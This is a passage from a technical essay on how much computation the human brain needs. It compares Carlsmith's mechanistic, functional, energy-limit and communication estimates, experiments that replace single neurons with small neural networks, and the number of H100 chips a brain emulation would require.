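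Recordings of brain activity give this idea some support. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that about ten variables can describe the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested that the brain may spread each variable across many neurons because single neurons are unreliable. A program on reliable hardware might then replace whole groups of neurons with a few numbers and need less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more persuasive than those for higher ones, though he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

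### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method uses a program that does the same job as a part of the brain, and an estimate of that part's size relative to the whole brain. With this method, researchers don't have to decide what to count inside a neuron.

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. The retina processes an image and sends the result to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that its main job is to detect edges and motion, which he had also programmed robots to do. His calculation runs as follows:

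1. Detecting an edge or a movement takes a robot about 100 calculations.
2. The retina does this about ten times a second for each of its 10^6 output fibres, so matching it takes 10^9 calculations per second.
3. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 10^5, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina can also anticipate the path of a moving object, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and adjust to very different levels of light. So 10^9 is probably too low for everything the retina does, although it may be about right for the two tasks Moravec had in mind.

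The scaling factor is just as uncertain. Sarpeshkar put the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, compared with Moravec's 0.02, which lowers the whole-brain figure to about 4×10^12. Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which gives 10^12 to 10^13. Moravec replied that neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15. None of these factors accounts for the ways the retina differs from the rest of the brain, such as being more specialised and probably learning less.

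More recent models of the retina need far more computation. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells will fire in response to natural images, a harder task than detecting edges. Carlsmith scaled up two such networks and got 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina, or 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain.

These figures depend heavily on how many cells can share a network. The lower one is based on a 2019 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, and on the assumption that a single copy could serve 2,500 cells at about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. In a typical experiment it serves only 5 to 15 cells, at about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell, which would make the retina's total 200 times higher. The researchers hadn't tried to find the smallest network that would work, so their results reveal little about how much computation is necessary. Carlsmith treats them as weak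 evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

### Scaling up from image recognition

Another comparison is between the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, and EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier. In 2020 it could sort photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, using about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP/s.

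To turn this into a figure for the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain's capacity goes into the same task. He also had to guess how many times larger the program would need to be to match human vision fully, since classifiers of that time often failed on unusual images. He multiplied 10^10 by that factor and divided the result by the share of the brain's capacity to get the whole-brain estimate.

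| Case | Share of the brain's capacity used for the task | Allowance for better performance | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

The middle case includes 10^15, but Carlsmith describes both of his guesses as "very made-up". The estimate also depends on the task, since a program that locates several objects in a picture used about 300 times as much computation as one that names the main object.

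It may not make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces, because the same neurons also respond to an animal's movements and to its sense of where it is. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, made similar comparisons in 2019 with programs for other tasks. A speech recogniser needed 10^9 FLOP/s, and he assumed that the task uses at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives no more than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A similar calculation for a translation program gave 10^13. Drexler concluded that 10^15 was probably sufficient. But each program did only one narrow task, and scaling up from it assumes that the brain's other functions need no more computation per unit of brain.

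### The energy ceiling

The limit method starts from physics. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second.

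An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it takes in two numbers and returns only one. With 8-bit numbers it erases at least eight bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Today's multiplier circuits also erase about 500 bits at intermediate steps of each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

These limits apply to a computer that does ordinary arithmetic, and the brain may work differently. In theory, a machine can carry out almost any computation while erasing very few bits, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, it could stay within its energy budget and still perform computations that an ordinary computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match.

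Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about this thought it very unlikely, because the brain's parts are so wasteful. A single spike in the cortex uses more than 10 billion times the Landauer minimum. The brain runs mainly on a molecule called ATP and can use at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very confident that the brain would need at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the ceiling below 2×10^19 FLOP/s. This is a good argument, but it depends on a judgement about biology and hardly uses Landauer's principle.

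The ceiling also doesn't show how far below it the brain operates. A V100 chip uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP, and the brain could be similarly far above that minimum.

The ceiling doesn't apply to emulation either. The roadmap's estimates of 10^22 and 10^25 both exceed it without contradicting it, because predicting a physical process can take much more computation than the process itself can perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't be used to run the computations a supercomputer can.

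### Why the communication method is unfinished

Computers need to move data as well as calculate, and a well-designed machine balances the two. If the brain is well designed in this sense, the speed at which it moves information could indicate how much it computes. Carlsmith included this method mainly to encourage further work and did not check the numbers.

Two rough estimates based on communication within the brain differ widely. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over longer distances. A V100 chip moves 10 to 300 times as much and runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, so the brain's computing power might be 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts used a standard test of how fast computers can follow links in a large network. It counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed, then applied the ratio of calculation to communication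 found in eight supercomputers to get 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

Neither attempt gives a reason to think that brains and computers should have the same balance. The balance in computers has changed over time, and brains evolved with different materials and constraints.

The comparison also depends on which resources it includes. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100 chips, which together run at 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. Comparing memory gives a figure thousands of times higher than comparing communication, using the same chip.

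### How much the agreement is worth

The estimates from different methods overlap between 10^13 and 10^17, but some overlap was likely because the ranges are so wide. The functional estimates alone run from 10^12 to 10^20, and the energy ceiling provides only an upper bound.

The methods also share some inputs. AI Impacts' communication estimate and the mechanistic estimate both start from the number of spikes arriving at synapses, so an error in the firing rate would affect both. Carlsmith trusts the energy ceiling partly because the other methods give lower numbers, so the ceiling isn't fully independent support for them. Amodei suggested arguments behind both the mechanistic and the functional methods. Carlsmith warns that his way of finding experts probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

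The image classifiers are the most useful independent check on the mechanistic range, because their computing needs don't depend on firing rates or synapses. If a program had needed 10^15 FLOP/s just to recognise objects, the range would have looked far too low. The check is weak because the scaling involves so much guesswork, and it can't show that the range is too high.

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence. The first allows an almost 50% chance that 10^15 is too little. It also doesn't imply that 10^15 is the best estimate of the minimum, which could be far lower.

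Carlsmith gives a median of about 10^15 operations per second, but only for one type of brain model, chosen because it best fits the mechanistic evidence. He sees little strong positive evidence that the brain requires more than 10^17. The main exceptions are the retina networks and a large network trained to imitate a single cortical neuron, which would imply about 10^21 for the whole brain. When he wrote in 2020, no known AI system could perform the full range of tasks the brain does, so he could not check the figure against one.

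## What accounts for the gap, and experiments on simplifying neurons

Most of the gap between 10^19 and 10^15 FLOP/s comes from how often a program updates each synapse. The 2025 emulation estimate multiplies 1.7×10^14 synapses by 8 FLOP and by 10,000 updates a second, which gives 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s. Functional estimates use about the same number of synapses but count an update only when a spike arrives, roughly once a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per update, that gives 1.7×10^14 to 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s.

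For the synapses, clock-driven updating contributes a factor of 10,000 to the gap. Detail per update contributes a factor of eight at most. It can even narrow the gap, because 100 FLOP per spike is about twelve times the arithmetic of one clock-driven update. Compartments contribute nothing because they belong to the neurons.

Neurons account for a significant share of the compute once synapses are no longer updated at every time step. The table starts from the 2025 model and makes one simplification at a time, assuming 86 billion neurons that each spike once per second.

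| Change to the model | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: clock-driven, five compartments per neuron | 1.4×10^19 | 3.0×10^17 | 1.4×10^19 | |
| Update synapses only when spikes arrive, at 100 FLOP each | 1.7×10^16 | 3.0×10^17 | 3.1×10^17 | 44 times |
| Use one compartment per neuron | 1.7×10^16 | 5.9×10^16 | 7.6×10^16 | 4 times |
| Use Izhikevich's two-variable neuron, updated every millisecond | 1.7×10^16 | 1.1×10^15 | 1.8×10^16 | 4 times |
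| Use one addition per arriving spike | 1.7×10^14 | 1.1×10^15 | 1.3×10^15 | 14 times |

Together the four changes reduce the total about 11,000-fold, but how much each one contributes depends on their order. Simplifying the neurons first would save only 2%, because synapses make up 98% of the clock-driven total. The switch to event-driven updates would then seem to explain almost the whole gap.

The 2008 compartment estimate, about 10^21 after correction, uses 10,000 compartments per neuron and has no separate term for synapses. It is about a million times larger than the figure for Izhikevich's neurons. The compartments account for a factor of 10,000, and using time steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1 adds a factor of 10. The remaining factor of about 10 comes from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which take about 120 FLOP per step, compared with 13 for Izhikevich's.

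### Which savings keep the copy faithful

Event-driven updating keeps every variable in the model and changes only the timing of the program's calculations. The program still needs each neuron's total input current at every step, but if the neuron's synapses share a decay time, it can keep one running total per compartment.

This also works for NMDA receptors, which pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual treatment, which multiplies the receptor's conductance by a factor that depends on voltage. A program can apply that factor to the running total. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that in large, dense networks with high firing rates, managing so many events could cancel out the computation saved.

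The other three changes in the table all remove biological detail. Modeling the neuron as a single compartment leaves out any computation in its dendrites. Izhikevich's model has no ion channels, and a synapse that only adds a fixed weight can't strengthen or weaken after recent spikes. An emulation can omit these details only if its neurons still fire as they would have otherwise, while a program that only has to do the brain's tasks just needs to perform well without them.

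Izhikevich's neurons may also save less compute than they appear to. His figure of 13 FLOP per millisecond is for a coarse simulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, greater accuracy or smaller time steps can raise it to hundreds or thousands. At 690, the saving over a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment in the 2025 model would disappear.

A program could instead keep each neuron's spikes and replace everything inside the cell with a model that needs less compute. A network of these substitutes would still count as an emulation if its builders chose the whole neuron as their level of detail, because the signals between neurons would have the same causes as in the original. Several groups have tested how accurate a substitute can be and how little compute it can use.

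### A deep network in place of one neuron

The required size of the substitute depends on what it has to match. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel predicted the output of a simulated pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, with a network of only two layers. One layer represented the dendrites and the other the threshold at the cell body. As the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains, such early work matched a neuron's average firing rate, but an emulation has to get individual spikes right.

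In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to predict a simulated neuron's voltage and the timing of every spike to the millisecond. The simulation was a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel. They fed it random input and gave the networks the same input.

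Accuracy here is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Simulated cell | Network that gave a good fit | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
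| Complete layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

Modeling the complete cell required a temporal convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the record of recent input. The network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers and reports good predictions for inputs very unlike those used in training.

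NMDA receptors account for most of the extra depth. Their current depends on the local voltage, so synapses close together on a dendrite amplify one another, and the effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. Even without these receptors, the cell could not be matched by the single hidden unit that had matched a point neuron, so other features of the cell matter too.

An AUC of 0.99 can still leave many false alarms, because the simulated cell fires only about once a second and 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds contain no spike. The threshold Beniaguev and colleagues used to turn scores into predicted spikes gave false alarms in 0.2% of the empty milliseconds, or about two per second. Some of these are only slightly mistimed, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as a false alarm. But in an emulation, every wrong spike would go on to thousands of other cells. The experiment tested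 one cell on input prepared in advance, so it couldn't show how such errors build up.

### The substitute can take more computing than the cell model

*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study of dendrites, puts the size of the seven-layer network at 9.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond, the network needs:

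9.2×10^6 × 2 × 1,000 = 1.8×10^10 FLOP per simulated second

Running one copy for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 1.6×10^21 FLOP/s, which is the 10^21 figure Carlsmith mentions as possible evidence for a higher requirement. The multiplication is correct, but the result is a poor guide to how much compute the brain requires.

The equations that the network replaced probably need less arithmetic than the network does. The simulated cell has 1,278 inputs, two on each dendritic segment (one excitatory and one inhibitory), so it has 639 segments. If each segment takes 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, Izhikevich's figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the whole cell would take 7.7×10^8 FLOP/s, or 1/24 as much as the network. Those equations cover only two kinds of voltage-sensitive channel. If 12 kinds take six times as much arithmetic, the difference narrows to a factor of four,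 and a finer time step could eliminate it.

Beniaguev and colleagues nevertheless found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. They took this as a sign that the network needs far fewer computational resources, but a program can run faster without doing less arithmetic. A convolutional network can process every millisecond of a recording at once, because all the input is known beforehand. In a running brain model, each neuron's input depends on what other neurons did a moment earlier, so the program has to go through time in order and would lose much of that speed advantage.

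They also call the size of their network an upper bound on the cell's complexity, because they tried only two types of network and training may have missed a smaller solution. *Parallel functional architectures* notes that accuracy had almost levelled off at four layers.

The whole-brain figure is also an overestimate because layer 5 pyramidal cells are among the largest neurons in the brain, while most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 3×10^20 FLOP/s.

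### The same cell with 8,000 parameters

Much of the convolutional network's size comes from how it handles time. It has no memory, so its first layer needs a separate weight for every input at every recent time step. A four-layer version trained for *Parallel functional architectures* has 40 first-layer filters, each covering 2,200 inputs over 350 milliseconds. At one weight per input per millisecond, these filters have 30.8 million weights, almost all of the network's 31 million parameters.

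A recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from one step to the next, avoids this. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed one for the same cell and the same data. Their ELM neuron repeats four steps every millisecond:

1. Each arriving spike adds to a trace that fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the current memory and calculates a change to the memory.
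3. About 20 memory units, each fading at its own rate, take in that change.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, so the small network receives 45 sums instead of 1,278 separate inputs. Spieler and colleagues adopted an AUC of 0.991 from the earlier work as the standard for a good fit. The last two columns of the table assume 2 FLOP per parameter per millisecond.

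| Substitute for the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 9.2 million | 0.9911 | 1.8×10^10 | 1.6×10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | At least 0.991 | 5.3×10^8 | 4.6×10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | At least 0.991 | 1.1×10^8 | 9×10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | At least 0.991 | 1.6×10^7 | 1.4×10^18 |
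| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1×10^7 | 9×10^17 |

The estimate based on imitating this cell fell more than a thousandfold within three years, without any new knowledge about the brain. Unlike the convolutional network, the Branch-ELM also takes less arithmetic than the cell's own equations, by a factor of 50 to 300.

Event-driven updates would reduce the figure further. In the smallest Branch-ELM, 2,925 of the 5,329 parameters are weights for individual synapses, which a program needs only when a spike arrives. The other 2,404 require 4.8 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 4×10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If only the 16 billion cortical neurons need to be modeled this way, the total is about 8×10^16 FLOP/s.

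Simpler substitutes did much worse. Spieler and colleagues fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data and got an AUC of only 0.9117. The fitted model may have stayed below its firing threshold, so poor fitting could explain part of the low score. But an ELM neuron has no such threshold, and with one memory unit and no hidden layer it still reached only 0.9255. Good predictions required 10 to 20 memory units and a non-linear step between the synapses and the memory.

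The Branch-ELM works only if its designers know which synapses are neighbours. Its accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues grouped the inputs without regard to position. Someone building an emulation this way would need to know where each synapse is on the dendrites as well as which cells it connects.

All of these substitutes imitate a simulated rat neuron, and human neurons seem to be harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares networks trained on rat and human cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. With 128 units per network layer, the networks predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every depth tested. Human cells have larger and more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Accurate substitutes for human neurons may therefore need more computation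 than those for rat neurons.

The simulated cells also had fixed synapses. Matching one shows that a small network can reproduce what a neuron does over a few seconds, but not whether the network would change with experience as a neuron does.

Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, moved from single cells towards circuits. Their substitute, part convolutional network and part LSTM, reproduced the way NMDA receptors boost inputs that arrive close together in time. They also used it to show how the amount of NMDA current changes a cell's firing under realistic network input. In a commentary, *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, Davison and Appukuttan (2022) suggest that artificial networks could make large-scale brain simulations efficient. Their argument is about speed and doesn't depend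 on using fewer FLOP.

### Distilling a whole emulation

In machine learning, distillation means training a small network to reproduce the output of a larger one. Someone with a working emulation could try to distil all of it, or one region at a time, into a network that needs less compute. How well this works depends on whether the small network learns from the emulation's spikes or only from its behaviour.

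Spikes can carry a lot of information. A neuron that fires once a second at unpredictable moments produces about 11 bits per second when its spikes are timed to the millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, the total is at most about 10^12 bits per second, though the true figure is lower because neurons often fire together. The emulation's synaptic weights hold about 8×10^14 bits, at 4.7 bits per synapse. At the upper limit of 10^12 bits per second, 13 minutes of spikes would carry as much information as all the weights.

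Working from spikes also lets the builders divide the problem. They could record everything that enters and leaves one region, train a small network to turn the input into the output, and put that network into the emulation to see whether the other regions still behave normally. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings from living brains often can't determine a model's parameters, because different settings can produce the same activity. With an emulation, researchers could stimulate any neuron, return to the same starting state and try again. They could also collect as much data as their budget allowed. Data from living animals is much scarcer. Even for *C. elegans*, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that highly predictive models without built-in biology would need almost ten times the existing recordings.

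Behaviour carries far less information. Someone speaking two or three words a second produces perhaps 25 bits per second, and would take about a million years to express 8×10^14 bits. A distilled network wouldn't need every weight, and it could start from general knowledge of how people talk and act. But whatever it learned about this particular person would still have to come from the limited information in their behaviour, so it would have the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary.

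Behaviour over months is harder to reproduce than behaviour over seconds, even with full access to the spikes, partly because there are fewer examples of it. An hour of emulation provides 3,600 examples of what the brain does in one second, while a year of emulation provides only one example of how a year of experience changes a person. At 5×10^17 FLOP/s, producing that example takes 1.6×10^25 FLOP and, at normal speed, a year.

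The network also has to change in the right way. Synaptic weights are nearly constant over a few seconds, so training can build their effects into a fixed network. Over months the weights change, so the network has to predict them too. A simplification that merges thousands of synapses into one number can't change them individually, and the brain may store a particular memory by changing individual synapses.

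Even a perfect distillation of an emulation would reproduce its errors, including any slight mistakes in its learning rules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe long-term plasticity as hard to study because it involves complex molecular processes that unfold over hours or days in living tissue.

It is also hard to check whether a distilled copy is accurate. Brain activity is probably chaotic, so even an accurate copy could diverge from the original. Researchers would have to compare the range of outcomes over many long runs of each.

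### Which reductions have evidence behind them

Of the reductions in the first table, only the switch to event-driven synapses has a mathematical justification that doesn't depend on what the brain is doing. This switch lowers the total from 1.4×10^19 to 3.1×10^17 FLOP/s. Long-term plasticity could add back some of that compute, particularly if calcium levels need frequent updates.

The neuron experiments support a large reduction in the compartment estimates. Models with 15 to 20 memory units in place of 639 segments still predicted individual spikes well, so an emulation probably doesn't need 10,000 compartments per neuron just to reproduce a cell's output over short periods. This evidence comes from isolated model cells with fixed synapses. It doesn't apply to the 10^25 estimate, because none of these experiments involved replacing a model of the cell's metabolism.

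The same experiments are evidence against simplifying to point neurons, at least for large cortical cells in an emulation. The accurate substitute that uses the least compute needs about 4.8 million FLOP/s, while the table allows 13,000 FLOP/s for an Izhikevich neuron. A better substitute may be found, as one was between 2020 and 2023, but nobody has shown that an accurate one can run on 13,000 FLOP/s.

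The remaining gap, from about 3×10^17 down to the functional estimate of 10^15, is a factor of about 300, or about 80 if only cortical neurons need detailed substitutes. This last reduction depends on the assumption that a program can do the brain's tasks without matching the spikes of individual neurons. The assumption may well be right, since the same task can usually be done in many ways, but experiments that score a substitute on how well it copies a neuron can't test it.

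## Whether operations in brain simulations and in neural networks are the same unit

An addition is the same operation in a spiking brain model as in a neural network, but the chips that run today's AI do fewer operations per second on the brain model. They have to fetch new data for nearly every operation, and they can't use their fastest circuits. A thousandfold gap in required FLOP/s between the two programs therefore doesn't mean a thousandfold gap in the hardware they need.

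### Reused data and scattered data

Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on dense matrix multiplication, which combines a large table of weights with a table of inputs. Each weight and each input is used many times, so the chip can load a number once and reuse it. Without this reuse, each multiplication would need three reads (an input, a weight and a running total) and one write, according to *Sustainable AI* (2025), a study of the mathematics of spiking networks. Reuse removes nearly all of that traffic. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 1.4×10^11 FLOP, but at 16 bits per number the two matrices and their product fill only 10^8 bytes, which works out to about 1,400 FLOP per byte.

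When a neuron in a brain model fires, the program looks up its thousands of targets, reads a weight for each, and adds that weight to the target's input at the right time. The targets are scattered across memory, and the program does not need those weights again until the neuron next fires, perhaps a second later. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that on conventional chips, such programs spend most of their running time waiting for data.

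Storing the connections as a dense matrix would avoid the scattered reads, but a matrix for 86 billion neurons would have 7.4×10^21 entries, and only about one in 43 million would represent a synapse.

### What one chip delivers

The H100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, has general-purpose units that can carry out any sequence of operations, and matrix units that only multiply blocks of numbers and add up the results. The speeds below come from the specification published by the chip's maker, NVIDIA, except the dense 16-bit figure, which comes from Spheron, a company that rents out H100s. One teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.

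| Units and number format | TeraFLOP/s | Relative to 32-bit general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 64-bit | 34 | 0.5 |
| General-purpose, 32-bit | 67 | 1 |
| Matrix, 16-bit, dense | 989 | 15 |
| Matrix, 16-bit, half the weights zero | 1,979 | 30 |
| Matrix, 8-bit, half the weights zero | 3,958 | 59 |

The last two figures include operations that the chip never performs. If two of every four weights are zero, the matrix units skip the multiplications by those zeros, but the rating still includes those multiplications.

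Brain simulations run on the general-purpose units, so a neural network gets about fifteen times as many FLOP from the same chip. Lower precision accounts for part of this, since the general-purpose units also run about twice as fast on 16-bit numbers, at roughly 130 teraFLOP/s. The matrix units account for the remaining factor of seven or eight.

This difference can change whether a simulation appears to fit on a given cluster. Zanichelli and colleagues judged that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, could run their clock-driven human model, which requires 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s. They rated the cluster at over 10^20 FLOP/s, but that figure is for matrix units. Its general-purpose units reach only 6.7×10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1.3×10^19 with 16-bit numbers, which is still just short of the requirement.

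Even that is optimistic, because the H100 can read only 3.35×10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. If each synapse's state takes up 16 bytes (four 32-bit numbers), a clock-driven update reads 16 bytes to do 8 FLOP. The memory can then supply enough data for only 1.7 teraFLOP/s, a fortieth of what the general-purpose units could do. The clock-driven model would need 209,000 H100s if arithmetic were the only limit, but reading every synapse 10,000 times a second raises that to about 8 million.

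### From FLOP/s to chips

Event-driven updating removes most of those reads. The revised estimate of 6×10^17 FLOP/s relies on this method, so it is a fairer test of what an emulation would require. The table converts this estimate to H100s in three ways. The data-movement row assumes that each synapse receives one spike per second, that each spike requires reading 32 bytes and writing 32, and that scattered access runs at 10 to 30% of the memory's rated speed.

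| Resource | Calculation | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6×10^17 FLOP/s ÷ 1.3×10^14 | About 5,000 |
| Moving synapse data | 1.1×10^16 bytes/s ÷ (3.4×10^11 to 1.0×10^12) | 11,000 to 32,000 |
| Holding synapse data | 2 to 3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes | 25,000 to 44,000 |

The machine has to meet the requirements in all three rows, so the largest one determines its size. Given the rough inputs, 20,000 to 40,000 chips is a fair summary. The arithmetic row is a little low because 6×10^17 was already halved for 16-bit numbers, and dividing by the 16-bit speed counts that saving twice. Correcting this gives about 9,000 chips, still far fewer than the memory requires. The lower memory figure depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would behave the same without them.

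A program that needed 10^15 FLOP/s of dense matrix multiplication would take one H100 running at full speed. The emulation needs 600 times as many FLOP/s but 25,000 to 44,000 times as many chips, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips. Converting from FLOP/s to chips therefore widens the gap by a factor of about 40 to 70. The matrix units account for a factor of seven or eight, and memory capacity accounts for the remaining factor.

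Faster chips won't necessarily bring brain emulation closer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak FLOP/s has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, these rates compound to factors of about 240, 10 and 5. Memory capacity has also lagged: El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, has about 42,000 times the processing speed that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Forecasts that date emulation by extrapolating FLOP/s per dollar therefore rely on the fastest-growing resource, which is also the one that limits emulation least.

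### What counts as one FLOP

Operation counts depend on conventions, particularly for the exponential function. A processor usually approximates an exponential with a series of multiplications and additions, which takes about 20 FLOP, but some authors count it as one operation. The standard Hodgkin-Huxley equations contain six exponentials per compartment, which would take 120 FLOP at 20 each, but the 2025 count includes only 69 FLOP per compartment per step. If it counts each exponential as one FLOP, counting 20 instead would raise the neurons' share of the emulation from 3.0×10^17 to 7.9×10^17 FLOP/s. The figure of 100 FLOP per spike for synapses does include about 20 for each of its three exponentials, so adding the neuron and synapse figures together mixes conventions.

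A program can also look up exponentials in a stored table, which replaces the FLOP with a memory read. Conversely, a program can use more FLOP to save memory. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, running a large brain simulation, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. The FLOP count for that run therefore reflected the computer's memory limits as much as the brain.

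The computing resources each operation needs depend on its precision. Schöfmann and colleagues found that 16-bit weights still gave accurate results in their simulation, which supports using the faster formats, but those weights were fixed. The usual 16-bit format holds about three decimal digits, so if learning changed a weight by 0.01%, the change would be lost to rounding. An emulation that forms memories would probably need to store some numbers with more digits, which takes more bytes.

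The method with the fewest operations is not always the fastest. *ADSEQ* (Landsmeer, Movahedin et al., 2025) compared ways of queuing spikes until they are due to arrive. Tree-shaped queues take the fewest steps in theory, and they did well on an ordinary processor. But on a graphics chip, simple circular buffers worked best for small networks, and on Google's TPU, an AI chip with special circuits for sorting, sorting the spikes worked best.

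### Units based on events

One alternative is to count synaptic operations. *SpikeQ* (2026), a study of compressing spiking networks, defines one synaptic operation as reading a weight, adding it to a neuron's voltage and transmitting a spike. If each neuron fires once per second, the brain's 1.7×10^14 synapses perform 1.7×10^14 of these operations per second, whatever time step the simulation uses.

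AI Impacts' communication estimate used a similar unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), and treated each arriving spike as one link followed in a network. By that count, the brain runs at 1.7×10^14 TEPS, the same number as before. TEPS is a better guide than FLOP/s to how well a computer handles scattered data.

Both units leave out the work inside neurons, which is a serious omission for a detailed model. In the event-driven count of 4.7×10^17 FLOP/s, delivering spikes and adjusting synapses at each spike takes only about 7% of the arithmetic. Two models with the same number of synaptic operations could therefore need very different machines. Neither unit suits a dense network, which uses every connection on every pass.

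Operations in brain simulations and in neural networks can be roughly compared by how much energy they use. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses, on four Graphcore IPUs, AI chips that keep all their data in fast memory beside the processors. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this model, and used 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so at full speed its matrix units use about 0.7 picojoules per FLOP. One simulated synaptic event therefore used as much energy as about 19,000 FLOP of dense multiplication on an H100.

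Each event is a single addition, but its share of the neuron updates brings the arithmetic to perhaps ten FLOP, so a FLOP in this simulation used around 2,000 times as much energy as one in a matrix multiplication. The comparison favors the H100 by assuming peak performance, which it rarely reaches, and simple neurons are the worst case because they do so little arithmetic per byte. Still, arithmetic was not the bottleneck, because when Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips to eight, the simulation slowed to 15.6 times real time.

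Simulations with more detailed neurons make better use of AI chips. *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023) tested a model of the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, with equations for the currents in each cell. The model ran much faster on a graphics chip and a TPU than on an ordinary processor, and the TPU version was many times faster than a hand-optimised program for graphics chips. However, cells in the inferior olive communicate mainly through electrical synapses, which need no queues of delayed spikes, so the test left out the part of brain simulation that these chips do worst.

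### Spiking and ordinary networks on the same task

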